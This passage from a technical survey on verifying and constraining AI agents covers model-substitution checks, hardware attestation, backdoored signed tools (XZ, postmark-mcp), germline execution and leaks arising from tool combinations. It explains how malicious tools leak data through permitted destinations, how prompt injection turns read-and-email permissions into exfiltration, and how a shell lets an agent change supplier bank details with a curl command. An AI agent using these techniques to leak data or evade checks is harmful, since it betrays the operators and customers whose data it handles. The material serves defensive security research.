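| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Answers from different models had an average match score of 0.114. A poor match is therefore strong evidence that a service claiming to run Haiku 4.5 is running something else, but weak evidence when the claimed model is Kimi K2.5. The best single threshold Zhou found was 0.146, barely below Kimi's own average, so genuine Kimi answers would often fail.

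The ranking may partly reflect differences between hosts, because Zhou sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to various hosts. The paper also reports 5,400 requests, although nine models answering 100 prompts ten times each would need 9,000. An operator who wants to rely on replay should measure the model it uses.

Replay also has to start from genuine input. If the accounts agent's helper secretly runs a different model and invents a supplier record, replaying the accounts agent will show only that it handled the invented record correctly. Zhou concludes that one unverifiable agent in a chain makes everything after it unverifiable.

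### What 100 passed checks prove

Let p be the share of real tasks on which a substituted model would fail the replay check. The chance that it passes n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below a small number α, the passes would have been surprising, so we can rule out such a large p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives Zhou's bound:

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

For 100 passed checks and α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(0.01), or about 3%. With 95% confidence, the model would fail the check on at most 3% of tasks. Ten checks give a bound of 26%, and 500 give 0.6%. Zhou's table uses the stricter α = 0.01, for which 100 checks give 4.5%.

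The formula assumes that the checks are a random sample of the agent's real work, that they are independent and that the model stays the same throughout. It also assumes that the provider can't recognize a check and switch to the correct model for it. A fixed set of test prompts wouldn't be a random sample, and the provider could probably recognize it, so the company should draw its checks from the invoices the agent actually processed.

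Even then, a 3% failure rate may be too high. Suppose a tampered model misbehaves only on invoices from one supplier, which make up one in a thousand. It would pass 100 random checks about 90% of the time. The bound also covers only failures that the comparison can detect. If the model changes one digit of a bank account number in a 3,000-character report, 99.97% of the characters still match.

Zhou tested replay against hidden behaviors that he trained into three small open models. It detected at least 90% of the altered models in every setup. But the training had changed their everyday answers so much that their match with the originals was only 0.057, which made them easy to detect. He leaves open whether replay can detect stealthier alterations.

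### Attestation from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. It can sign a report containing a hash of the code inside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) specifies that the hash covers the initial code and configuration, so the report may not cover what the program loads afterwards.

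In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside Amazon's version of this technology to prove to users that a specific safety filter had checked each answer. Producing the evidence took about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. Responses and filter checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. The larger machine cost 18.5 times as much, about $138 a month instead of $7.50.

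The evidence exposed every simulated attack, including a changed line in the filter's code and an altered answer. But the hardware measured the filter and the program around it, not the agent, which the developer loaded later and kept private. The hardware couldn't attest to the model either, because it ran on an outside company's servers. Jin and colleagues also warn against presenting the evidence as proof of safety, since one of their filters caught only 54% of unsafe content.

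Other projects extend the idea to groups of agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes a platform that puts several agents in one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single identity. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, describes CrossGuard, in which protected environments on Intel and AMD hardware can verify each other.

Researchers have forged attestation reports from secure hardware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did so with software alone on one older generation of AMD server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did so on newer Intel machines, using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD consider this kind of physical attack out of scope. As Sokolov notes, hardware attestation moves trust to the hardware vendor rather than removing the need for it. The physical attack matters most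 when the person being checked owns the machine. If the accounts agent runs in a large cloud provider's data center, a stolen password is a much more likely problem.

### Check intervals and the gap between check and use

Checking more often takes more processing time but gives a changed agent less time to act before it is detected. The table uses timings from Jin and colleagues, who report about 103 milliseconds to produce and verify the evidence.

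| Interval | Checks per day | Computing time per day | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 | 0.1 seconds | 24 hours |
| One hour | 24 | 2.5 seconds | 1 hour |
| Five minutes | 288 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| One minute | 1,440 | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute |

A change at a random moment would go unnoticed for half the interval between checks on average. An attacker who knows the schedule can make the change just after a check, so the company should plan for a change to go unnoticed for the full interval.

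A check takes so little computing time that the accounts agent could easily run one every five minutes. Comparing tool hashes takes even less, at 97 microseconds per call. That would add about 0.04 seconds over 400 calls in a morning, so the verifier could check the tool list at every call. Replay is the expensive check, because the company pays for a second answer each time. Replaying 5% of the agent's tasks would add roughly 5% to its model costs.

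A freshness rule can shorten the gap between check and use, but no interval removes it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a system can always change immediately after producing its evidence. In Kim and Kang's test with Codex, for example, the server changed a tool while calls were waiting.

If a tool runs on the company's own computer, the company can close most of this gap by copying the program to a place where nothing can alter it, then hashing and running that copy. It can't do this for a tool on someone else's server, where a narrow credential is the better protection because its limits hold however quickly the tool's code changes.

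### Credentials that expire on their own

An agent that fails a check has to lose access, and one way to ensure this is to revoke its credential. Singla's draft requires faster revocation for riskier permissions. For the least sensitive permissions, services may rely on a list of revoked agents that the registry updates every 15 minutes, but for sensitive ones they must query the registry at every interaction. The riskiest permission in a request determines which rule applies, and an operator can't choose the looser rule to save time.

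The draft also requires every credential to have an expiry time. Like a short-lived manifest, a short-lived credential lapses without a revocation message, even when nobody has noticed a problem. Suppose the verifier issues ten-minute credentials, and only to agents that pass attestation. If someone adds the web browser at 9:02 and the current credential expires at 9:10, the agent fails its next check and loses access at 9:10.

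Re-attestation depends on measuring the agent again at every renewal. If the service checks only that the agent still has its secret key, an altered agent can keep renewing forever.

Short credential lifetimes make the verifier a single point of failure, since an outage of more than ten minutes would stop every agent that relies on it. A stolen credential may also work until it expires, even after the theft is discovered, whereas a live check could reject it sooner. Singla's draft reduces that risk for sensitive permissions by requiring the agent to prove with each request that it holds the matching secret key. Ten-minute credentials would be enough for the accounts agent, but an agent that could make payments should also have a live revocation check, because a thief could empty an account within ten minutes.

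## Signed tools that cause harm within their permissions

Suppose the accounts agent passes every check described so far. Its manifest has a valid signature, its tool definitions match their hashes, and its latest attestation is five minutes old. `send_report` could still be copying every report to a stranger, because the valid signature covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the release.

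A signed tool can cause harm within its permissions if its publisher releases a package that contains hidden code, or if a company that runs the tool on its own servers changes what the tool does without changing its definition.

### XZ: a backdoor in a signed release

XZ Utils is free compression software that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs how an attacker took it over. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, was working unpaid, and another account complained about his slow releases. By December 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes into the project.

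On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor. It let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected server through SSH, the usual system for remote login, without logging in. Version 5.6.1 also contained the backdoor, and Jia Tan created and signed the release archives for both versions, according to Tukaani, the project's website. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the part that activated it was only in the archives.

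Freund, a developer, discovered the xz backdoor by accident when he noticed that SSH logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). He published his findings 34 days after the first backdoored release, on March 29. By then, few Linux distributions had adopted the bad versions, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions.

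If `read_invoice` had used XZ to unpack attachments, its publisher might have signed an update containing the backdoored library. The signature would have been valid and the tool's definition unchanged. A hash of the whole package would have changed, but it changes with every update. A network allowlist wouldn't have protected the SSH servers, because the attacker's commands arrived over the kind of connection those servers are meant to accept. Comparing the release archive with the public repository would have exposed the extra code.

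### postmark-mcp: one added line

The Postmark service delivers email for other companies' software. On September 15, 2025, someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to an outside address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17, 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first bad version.

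Some accounts exaggerate the case. The package was two days old when it turned malicious, although Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, writes of a tool that earned users' trust over months. Koi guessed its figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day from weekly downloads, while ThaiCERT counts 1,643 downloads in total. The backdoor also did not copy every email. In the code for version 1.0.18 that Snyk published, the extra line appears in the `sendEmail` tool but not in a second tool that sends emails from templates.

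Most of the checks in a manifest scheme would have missed the added blind copy. The tool's input schema never had a field for blind copies, so a client that hashed the definition would have found no change, and SchemaCaps accepts identical schemas. A rule limiting the recipient wouldn't have helped either, because the tool added the second address after the client had checked the first. Limiting which servers the tool could reach wouldn't have stopped the emails, because they left through Postmark's own servers, which the tool needed to reach.

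A client whose trust root required Postmark's signature would have refused the package at version 1.0.0, because Postmark had no connection with it and hadn't yet published its own MCP server on npm. A client that pinned the hash of the installed package would have stayed on a harmless version until someone approved the update. The company could also have found the extra recipient in its email logs, but only after the first theft.

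### Changes on someone else's server

XZ and postmark-mcp both ran on the victims' own machines, so investigators could examine the code. If an outside vendor hosts `lookup_supplier`, the accounts company has no package to hash, pin or read. The vendor could change the tool on Friday and restore it on Monday. There seems to be no well-documented case of this yet, though the change would be hard for a customer to notice.

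| Check | XZ | postmark-mcp | Hosted tool with an unchanged definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Passes | Fails, if the client accepts only Postmark's key | Passes |
| Hash of the tool definition | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Hash of the installed package | Shows a new version | Shows a new version | Not available |
| Allowlist of network destinations | Passes | Passes | Passes |
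| Comparison with the public source code | Fails | Fails, if compared with Postmark's own code | Not available |

### A leak to a permitted destination

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a validly signed tool that used an outside service to read text from scanned documents. The tool did this correctly, but it also sent the service confidential data from other documents. The policy allowed the tool to contact the service, but the service had no right to see that data.

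The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, software from Meta that restricts which files and network addresses an MCP server can use. The confidential data reached the service in all three trials of each of the seven configurations, although the strongest configurations blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address every time. Aun and colleagues don't call the leak a flaw in Meta's software, which controls where a program may send data but doesn't guarantee anything about what the data contains. The containers that Bühler and colleagues tested have the same limit.

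For a larger test, Aun and colleagues had a language model write malicious versions of a note-reading tool. They kept 91 that gave the same answers as the original and leaked data when nothing stopped them. A destination allowlist stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's host and none of the 20 that used a permitted host. The overall rate of 78% is a poor guide to real attacks, because the researchers chose the mix of destinations. The difference between the two groups is more informative, since an attacker who knows about the allowlist will choose a permitted destination.

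### Tracking where data flows

An alternative is to follow the data itself. The operator gives each document a set of labels and each destination a clearance, which is the set of labels it may see. If ℓ(x) stands for the labels on document x and c(d) for the clearance of destination d, then x may go to d only if

ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

For example, the company might label invoices "finance" and supplier records "bank". A text-recognition service cleared for "finance" could receive an invoice but not a supplier's record.

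Two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, apply such labels to what an agent's tools return. They label each reply mainly based on the tool and the inputs of the current call, which fails if the tool retains data from an earlier call. Aun and colleagues gave CaMeL a tool that received a private email in one call and returned its text in the next. CaMeL labeled the second reply public and allowed it to be sent to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked sending the same email directly. The test required the operator to have declared the tool free of side effects, a declaration CaMeL does not check.

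A tool can also mix data within a single call. If it holds an invoice and a supplier's record at the same time, it can include the supplier's bank details in its request to the text-recognition service, and labels on its reply won't prevent that.

### Germline execution

Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, which controls what a tool's code can read without trying to judge whether the code is trustworthy. The name comes from August Weismann's theory that nothing the body acquires during life passes into its reproductive cells.

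Suppose the accounts agent gains a tool that compares a scanned invoice with the supplier's record. The agent may see both documents, but the text-recognition service may see only the invoice. One call would go like this:

1. Before any calls, the software verifies the tool's signature and starts it in a clean process, the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never receives user data.
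2. When the agent calls the tool, the software groups the destinations by what they may see. It reads the labels and clearances but not the documents. Here the service and the agent form separate groups.
3. The software checks that the germline is still clean, then makes a copy of it for the service. This copy receives the invoice, but only the name of the supplier's record.
4. The copy has no network access, so it passes its request to a broker, a trusted program outside the tool. The broker sends the request, returns the reply, records both and destroys the copy when it finishes.
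5. The software makes a second copy for the agent, with both documents. If this copy tries to contact the service, the broker doesn't send the request. It compares the request with the recorded one and supplies the recorded reply if they match. If they differ, it returns a blank and logs the mismatch.
6. The second copy returns its result to the agent, with labels for everything that copy could have seen. The broker then destroys it.

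Hidden code can run in both copies, but it has no bank details to steal in the first and can't reach the service in the second.

A benign tool may need to keep data between calls, such as a session token. It can store this data with the broker, which labels it and keeps separate storage for each clearance level.

The software uses the destinations declared in the tool's manifest to decide which copies to make, even if the tool never contacts some of those destinations. Waiting until the tool contacts a destination would require fewer copies, but a malicious tool could then send a signal by choosing whether to make contact. In one test, a tool leaked a 64-bit secret over 64 calls when the software waited, and leaked nothing when the software fixed the copies in advance.

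### Test results and costs

The main experiment ran 51 attacks three times each, for a total of 153 runs per defense.

| Defense | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on tools' replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
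| Germline execution with one copy per call holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

The fifth row is an ablation, a test with part of the system removed. It shows that clearing a tool's memory isn't enough, because a copy that holds all the data can still mix it.

The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, and their detector looked for planted secrets in a handful of encodings, so the zero result would be weak evidence by itself. However, they also proved that, under their assumptions, a destination receives only information permitted for it, whatever the tool's code does. The value of this proof depends mainly on whether those assumptions hold in practice.

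A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a fresh process. The copies run one after another, so a call that needed three took 97 milliseconds. In a session without attacks, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy. Four official MCP servers also worked without changes and gave their usual answers in 780 calls, except for clock times.

### What germline execution leaves out

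The proof assumes that the operating system's kernel and the broker work correctly, that a copy can communicate only through the broker, that the germline has never held user data, and that labels are correct. If someone labels a supplier's record "finance" by mistake, the text-recognition service may receive it.

This method treats a call's arguments as public, so confidential text must be passed as a separate, labeled item. `send_report` takes the report's text as an argument, so the company would have to redesign the tool before the method could protect that text.

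The proof does not cover harmful commands. A tool can do damage without disclosing anything, for example by sending the supplier system a command to delete a record. The proof also excludes timing channels, in which a program signals information by when it acts. Running the copies one at a time cut one such channel from at least 38 bits per second to at most 0.61.

Germline execution would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp. Clearances apply to whole web hosts, and the blind copy was an extra instruction to Postmark's host, which had to receive each email to deliver it.

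Hosted tools get weaker protection because the operator can't copy a program that runs on someone else's server. The software assumes that every reply could contain anything the host was cleared to see. In one test, this stopped a hosted tool from leaking two planted secrets to a public site. It also blocked three public posts from a harmless tool, while ordinary labels blocked one. Neither method controls what a vendor does with data it has legitimately received, so the company's best protection is to send the vendor less data.

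### Rebuilding, reviewing and delaying releases

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Lins and colleagues point out that reproducible builds would have helped with XZ only if people had built from the public repository, because everyone who started from the bad archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Of about 61 important Debian packages they examined, only 10 used an archive generated directly from the project's repository. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) suggests isolating the phases of a build from one another, which would have kept the disguised test files out of the finished XZ library.

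Google's OSS Rebuild project rebuilds packages independently. It won't vouch for a package that contains code missing from the public repository, according to Google's *Open Source Security*. But the project covers only the most popular packages on three registries, and postmark-mcp probably wouldn't have qualified. Rebuilding also can't help when the malicious code is in the public source.

Independent review can catch that if the reviewers look in the right place. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each module and test it in a sandbox. The XZ attacker hid code in test files, where a reviewer had little reason to look, and got a Google testing service to switch off a check that might have exposed the backdoor. Automated review can also miss malicious code. When Aun and colleagues disguised the code of 52 malicious releases, a scanner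 flagged one. Running the releases for three calls with decoy data exposed 28.

Review is more promising for small updates to small tools. According to Snyk, the only notable difference between the last harmless version of postmark-mcp and version 1.0.18 was the blind-copy line. Anyone who compared the two would have had a good chance of spotting it.

Running a server locally at a fixed version lets the company review the code, prevents silent changes, and allows the company to delay updates. A six-week delay would have avoided both XZ, which took 34 days to come to light, and postmark-mcp, which took about eight. But security fixes would also arrive six weeks late, and if everyone waited, fewer people would be using new versions and noticing problems such as the slow logins that exposed XZ. The fixed version also has to be safe. Koi notes that installed copies of postmark-mcp kept working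 after its author deleted the package from npm.

For the accounts agent, the company should run the three tools locally where it can, pin the packages as well as the definitions, and have someone read each update. Germline execution makes more sense for an agent that handles data at several levels of confidentiality and uses tools too large to review.

### The case for signing

A harder case for signing came on May 11, 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a software project. They had taken over the project's own release process without stealing a long-lived signing key, so the packages came with valid signed records that named the correct source repository and build system.

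SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used framework for such records, replied that the records are evidence of what happened and that users still need a policy for judging it. The build system did not meet SLSA's stricter level, which requires isolation between builds and would have blocked this attack. Both release runs had failed, so an alert on packages from failed runs could have exposed the problem within minutes.

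SLSA also argues that ordinary signed records are already useful, because an impostor can't produce a valid record from a repository they don't control. Users of postmark-mcp lacked this protection.

Signatures also make a bad release easier to trace. After the XZ backdoor was discovered, Collin could state that he had made every archive that carried his signature and that Jia Tan had signed the ones he made himself. Users then knew which archives to distrust. If the accounts company records the hash of every package it installs, it can find each machine with a bad version soon after a warning.

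Responsibility is a weaker argument, since a signature identifies a key and the person behind it may be unknown. Lins and colleagues, for example, presume that "Jia Tan" is a pseudonym. If the publisher is known, though, a signature can support a serious accusation. When germline execution logs a mismatch, the operator can rerun the signed release with and without the confidential document. If the tool is deterministic and its requests differ, this proves that the release lets forbidden data affect what it sends, and the signature shows whose release it was. An outsider can repeat the test in about a third of a second. Customers of a hosted tool can't get this proof because they never have the code to rerun.

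## General-purpose tools and combinations of permitted tools

An agent can do harm even if every tool it uses does exactly what its definition says. A shell, for instance, can do almost anything the computer can do. Narrow tools can also be dangerous in combination, as when an agent reads a confidential file with one and emails it to a stranger with another. In both cases, an accurate manifest may still give its reader little idea of what the agent can do.

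### One entry for thousands of actions

A shell runs typed commands, a code interpreter runs programs that the model writes, and a browser tool can click on anything a web page offers. Suppose some suppliers send invoices in odd file formats, and an accountant asks for a shell so that the accounts agent can convert them. The manifest would gain one entry:

```json
"run_command": {
  "definition_hash": "sha256:d18e...",
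  "arguments": { "command": "up to 2,000 characters" }
}
```

The manifest entry for `run_command` looks much like the entry for `lookup_supplier`, whose only argument is a five-digit supplier number. `lookup_supplier` allows 100,000 different calls, all of which fetch a record, but a 2,000-character command can be almost any short program. Zhou calls tools like `lookup_supplier` bounded and tools like `run_command` unbounded. A manifest can correctly record that an agent has an unbounded tool, but nobody can tell from the entry what code the agent will run.

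The shell changes the agent's powers even inside a container that enforces the manifest's lists of files and network addresses.

| Action | Three original tools | Shell without a container | Shell in a container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert an invoice to another format | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read the accountant's other files | No | Yes | No |
| Send data to an unlisted website | No | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | If a login it can use allows changes | If a login it can use allows changes |
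| Email a stranger | No | Yes | If the mail login allows any recipient |

Nobody has added `update_supplier` to the manifest, but the agent can now build it from a single command. `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, is enough:

```
curl -X PATCH https://suppliers.example.com/records/SUP-40817 \
     -d '{"bank_account": "..."}'
```

A list of permitted commands wouldn't help much. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on business software, including the platform made by their employer, ServiceNow. In one set of tests on that platform, 97.3% of the terminal agent's calls were `curl` commands. The researchers point out that permitting `curl` gives the agent access to the platform's entire programming interface, and that forbidding it leads the agent to write a short script instead.

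Tools that look narrow can also act as general-purpose tools. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent with a fixed set of tools reached data that none of those tools exposed, by creating and running a script on the platform. Approving a tool that can create scripts may therefore let an agent run arbitrary code.

Official permission levels don't reliably reflect such differences either. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses at which software can request an operation) and one that reaches 355.

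### Harmless alone, dangerous together

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a distribution list. The company permits each of these calls, but together they leak salary data outside the company, even without an attacker.

An attacker can deliberately cause the same result if an agent may read private data, receive text from outsiders and send messages to anyone. The attacker sends the agent text containing an instruction to message the private data back. Many office jobs need all three permissions, and each seems reasonable by itself.

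The accounts agent already reads supplier records, which contain bank details, and invoices, which outsiders write. Only the one-address limit on `send_report` keeps it from having the full combination. If someone asked to remove that limit, an approver who considered the request alone would see an ordinary email tool.

Removing one of the three permissions prevents this kind of theft, but other combinations can still cause harm. For example, an agent that can read outside text and edit supplier records could redirect a payment without sending anyone a message.

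Such weaknesses seem to be common. Jiang and colleagues cite ChainFuzzer, a testing tool that reported 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools, across 19 of 20 agent applications.

### Working out everything an agent can reach

A manifest lists single permissions, while the risk depends on everything the agent can reach by using them in sequence. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, makes this exact with rules of the form S → T, meaning that an agent with every capability in the set S can obtain those in T. To find everything reachable from a starting set A, a program applies each rule whose conditions A meets, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure, cl(A). If F is the set of forbidden outcomes, A is safe when

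cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

For the accounts agent, one rule might be:

{read supplier records, email any address} → {leak bank details}

| Starting permissions | What the closure adds | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Read supplier records | Nothing | Yes |
| Email any address | Nothing | Yes |
| Both | Leak bank details | No |

Here, two safe sets of permissions combine into an unsafe one. Spera uses an equally small example to prove that this can happen, and acknowledges that security researchers have long known that permissions combine. So approving permissions one at a time can't establish that the whole list is safe. The same applies to groups of agents. If the accounts agent can read records, a marketing agent can email strangers, and the two can exchange messages, they can leak bank details together.

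An ordinary diagram with arrows from one permission to another can't represent this danger, because neither permission leads to the leak on its own. It would need an extra node for having both.

Computing a closure is fast, taking time proportional to the size of the rules, so the company's software could compute one for every draft manifest and warn the approver about any forbidden outcome that a new permission makes reachable. Spera also states that it is computationally hard to check whether a given combination is minimally unsafe, meaning that it is unsafe but removing any one permission would make it safe. This appears to be a mistake, because the check needs only one closure for the whole combination and one more for each permission removed. Listing all such combinations is hard, however, because there can be exponentially many.

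Of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, 42.6% contained a step that depended on several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common in ordinary work, though the figure doesn't measure how many were dangerous.

If nobody writes a rule saying that two tools together can leak data, the closure will omit that risk and the program will report that the tools are safe. For a shell, it is more realistic to assume that the agent can reach everything the shell's account and network allow.

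### Reviewing tools in pairs

Acharya and Gupta propose a composition policy that assigns "allow", "deny" or "audit" to each ordered pair of tools. Order matters because reading a record and then sending an email can leak the record, while the reverse order can't. With n tools, there are n² ordered pairs, counting a tool followed by itself, and nᵏ possible sequences of k calls.

| Tools | Ordered pairs | Sequences of three calls | Sequences of four calls |
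|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 6,250,000 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 | 1,600,000,000 |

A person can review the accounts agent's nine pairs in a few minutes. At a minute each, 2,500 pairs would take a working week, and there would be far too many four-call sequences to review by hand.

Suppose the company replaced `send_report` with `send_email`, which can write to anyone. A policy might look like this:

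| First tool | Then `read_invoice` | Then `lookup_supplier` | Then `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | Allow | Allow | Audit |
| `lookup_supplier` | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| `send_email` | Allow | Allow | Audit |

How well this works depends on whether "then" means the next call or any later call in the session. If it means the next call, an agent can look up a supplier, read an invoice and then send the email, and the policy will only log it. If it means any later call, the agent can't send any email after looking up a supplier. That would prevent the leak but also block the morning report, because the agent has to check the suppliers before writing it. The policy checks only the tools' names, so it can't distinguish an email to the team from one to a stranger.

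Acharya and Gupta haven't built or tested their design. They say the full architecture, which includes composition policies, covers 91% of known types of attack, but they got this figure only by matching 21 of 23 types to a defense on paper.

### ChainCaps: permissions that shrink along a chain

ChainCaps attaches permissions to data instead of to pairs of tools. Each piece of data carries a budget, which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

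B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Pass(t) is the upper limit that the tool's manifest sets on the permissions of anything the tool produces. As with a sub-agent's manifest, because of the intersection, data can lose permissions along a chain but can't gain any.

| Data | May go to the accounts team | May go to the outside auditor | May go to a public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public price list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
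| Invoice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No |
| Summary of all three | Yes | No | No |

The agent can't send the summary to the auditor, no matter how often it rewords the text. If someone decides the auditor should have the summary, they can issue a signed exception that works once, only for that data and destination.

ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers and can't trace which documents influenced a given sentence, so it applies the budgets of everything the model has read so far. This prevents leaks, but it also stops an agent that has read one confidential record from sending even public information to an outsider. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, ChainCaps raised false alarms in 45% of cases. Clearing the accumulated budget between tasks cut this to 20%.

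Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks. ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25% to 68%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%, and agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The proxy typically added 0.13 milliseconds per call. The researchers chose attacks that exploit combinations of tools, so the rates without ChainCaps are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed in ordinary office work.

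The results depended heavily on who wrote the tools' manifests.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Written naively | 27.3% | 50% |

A poor manifest let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. A checklist recovered most of the benefit (middle row), which is encouraging for a company without a security expert.

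Many of the attacks that still succeeded involved scripts that the agent wrote and later ran, or data that passed between programs inside a shell. General-purpose tools weaken this defense too, because the proxy can inspect the command that enters the shell but not what happens to the data there.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A company that wanted to keep the shell could use a program to read each command and block the harmful ones, but a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits how good such a program can be. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, such as never sending bank details to a stranger. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property. Any checker must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all, although it may still handle many programs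 correctly.

From this Zhou argues that an agent can't have the most capability, performance and security at once, and considers three cases:

1. The agent can run any code and the operator verifies everything. Checking then costs at least as much as the original work, so at most half of the computing power does anything useful. With k independent verifiers, the useful share is at most 1/(k + 1).
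2. The agent has only bounded tools. The operator can prepare a table of valid inputs and outputs in advance, and each check is a quick lookup.
3. The agent can run any code and the operator checks only a little of it. Some harmful behavior then goes unnoticed.

The broad conclusion is sensible, but Rice's theorem supports less of it than Zhou suggests. Zhou lists the result as proved in the introduction, but in the detailed discussion calls it an informal observation and leaves a formal proof to future work.

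The figure of one half comes from a separate assumption, that the only general way to check a computation is to run it again. Running a model again can show that the declared model produced an answer, but not that the answer is safe. If an instruction hidden in an invoice caused the model to give an unsafe answer the first time, it will probably do so again, and the check will pass.

Tables can do less than the second case implies. `send_report` accepts up to 5,000 characters of text, so nobody could list all its valid inputs. Checking the recipient against the manifest is still almost instant, because it doesn't require understanding the text.

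Restricted languages avoid part of the problem because the theorem applies to languages that can express any program. If a language has no unlimited loops and no command for opening a network connection, a checker may be able to determine everything that matters about a program written in it. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), for example, relates Spera's closures to Datalog, a query language so limited that its computations always finish. However, some legitimate jobs cannot be written in such a language.

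Another way to avoid the problem is to use a sandbox, which makes it unnecessary to predict what a program will do. If a container has no network connection and no flaws, no program inside it can contact a stranger, whatever its code. But if the container can reach the supplier system, the operator must again decide which requests to that system are harmful.

### Narrower tools or narrower effects

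The accountant wanted a shell only to convert invoices. A tool called `convert_invoice`, which takes an invoice number and a file format, would do the same job without letting the agent write commands. Someone has to build it, though, and update it when a supplier starts using another format.

AgenticOS, an operating system that Zhao and colleagues propose, would apply this approach to everything an agent does. Agents would get specific operations, such as running a project's tests or fetching structured data from a declared address, and couldn't start arbitrary programs or open arbitrary connections. Before an agent started, a program called Weaver would generate the agent's interfaces from the manifest and reject any code that referred to an undeclared operation. High-risk agents might have to use a restricted language containing only the declared operations.

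Zhao and colleagues concede that permitted operations could still cause harm in combination. An agent might fetch internal data, summarize it, save the summary and upload it, all within its manifest. They therefore also propose labeling data by its source and mapping which operations can pass data to which others. An agent could still leak a little information through the timing or length of its permitted messages. The design has not been built, so nobody knows how much ordinary work it would allow.

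The alternative is to keep the shell and limit what any command can achieve. Bechard and colleagues recommend read-only credentials for agents that only look things up, network access to only the necessary platform, and a separate program that adds the credential to each request so the agent never has access to it. With a read-only credential, the supplier system would reject the `curl` command shown earlier. Bechard and colleagues didn't test these measures against attackers, and their own software still stores the credential where the agent can read it.

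### The cost in completed tasks

Narrow permissions are less attractive if they keep agents from doing their jobs. Bechard and colleagues tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Depending on the model, agents with publicly available sets of narrow tools completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, while agents with a terminal completed 73% to 79%.

Missing tools explain part of the gap. The ServiceNow set, for example, had no suitable tool for 210 of that platform's 330 tasks. On the 444 tasks possible with every kind of access, agents succeeded 52% to 60% of the time with narrow tools and, again, 73% to 79% with the terminal. The narrow tools often let the agent fill in only a few of the fields a task required.

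The researchers also gave two of the models a single tool that could send any request to the platform, but no shell. These agents completed 73.5% and 79.2% of the tasks, slightly more than the same models did with a terminal. The benefit therefore came mostly from flexible access to the platform rather than from the shell. As a compromise, which the study didn't test, an agent could have a general request tool while its manifest restricts the kinds of request and the addresses. The accounts agent's manifest might permit only requests that read supplier records.

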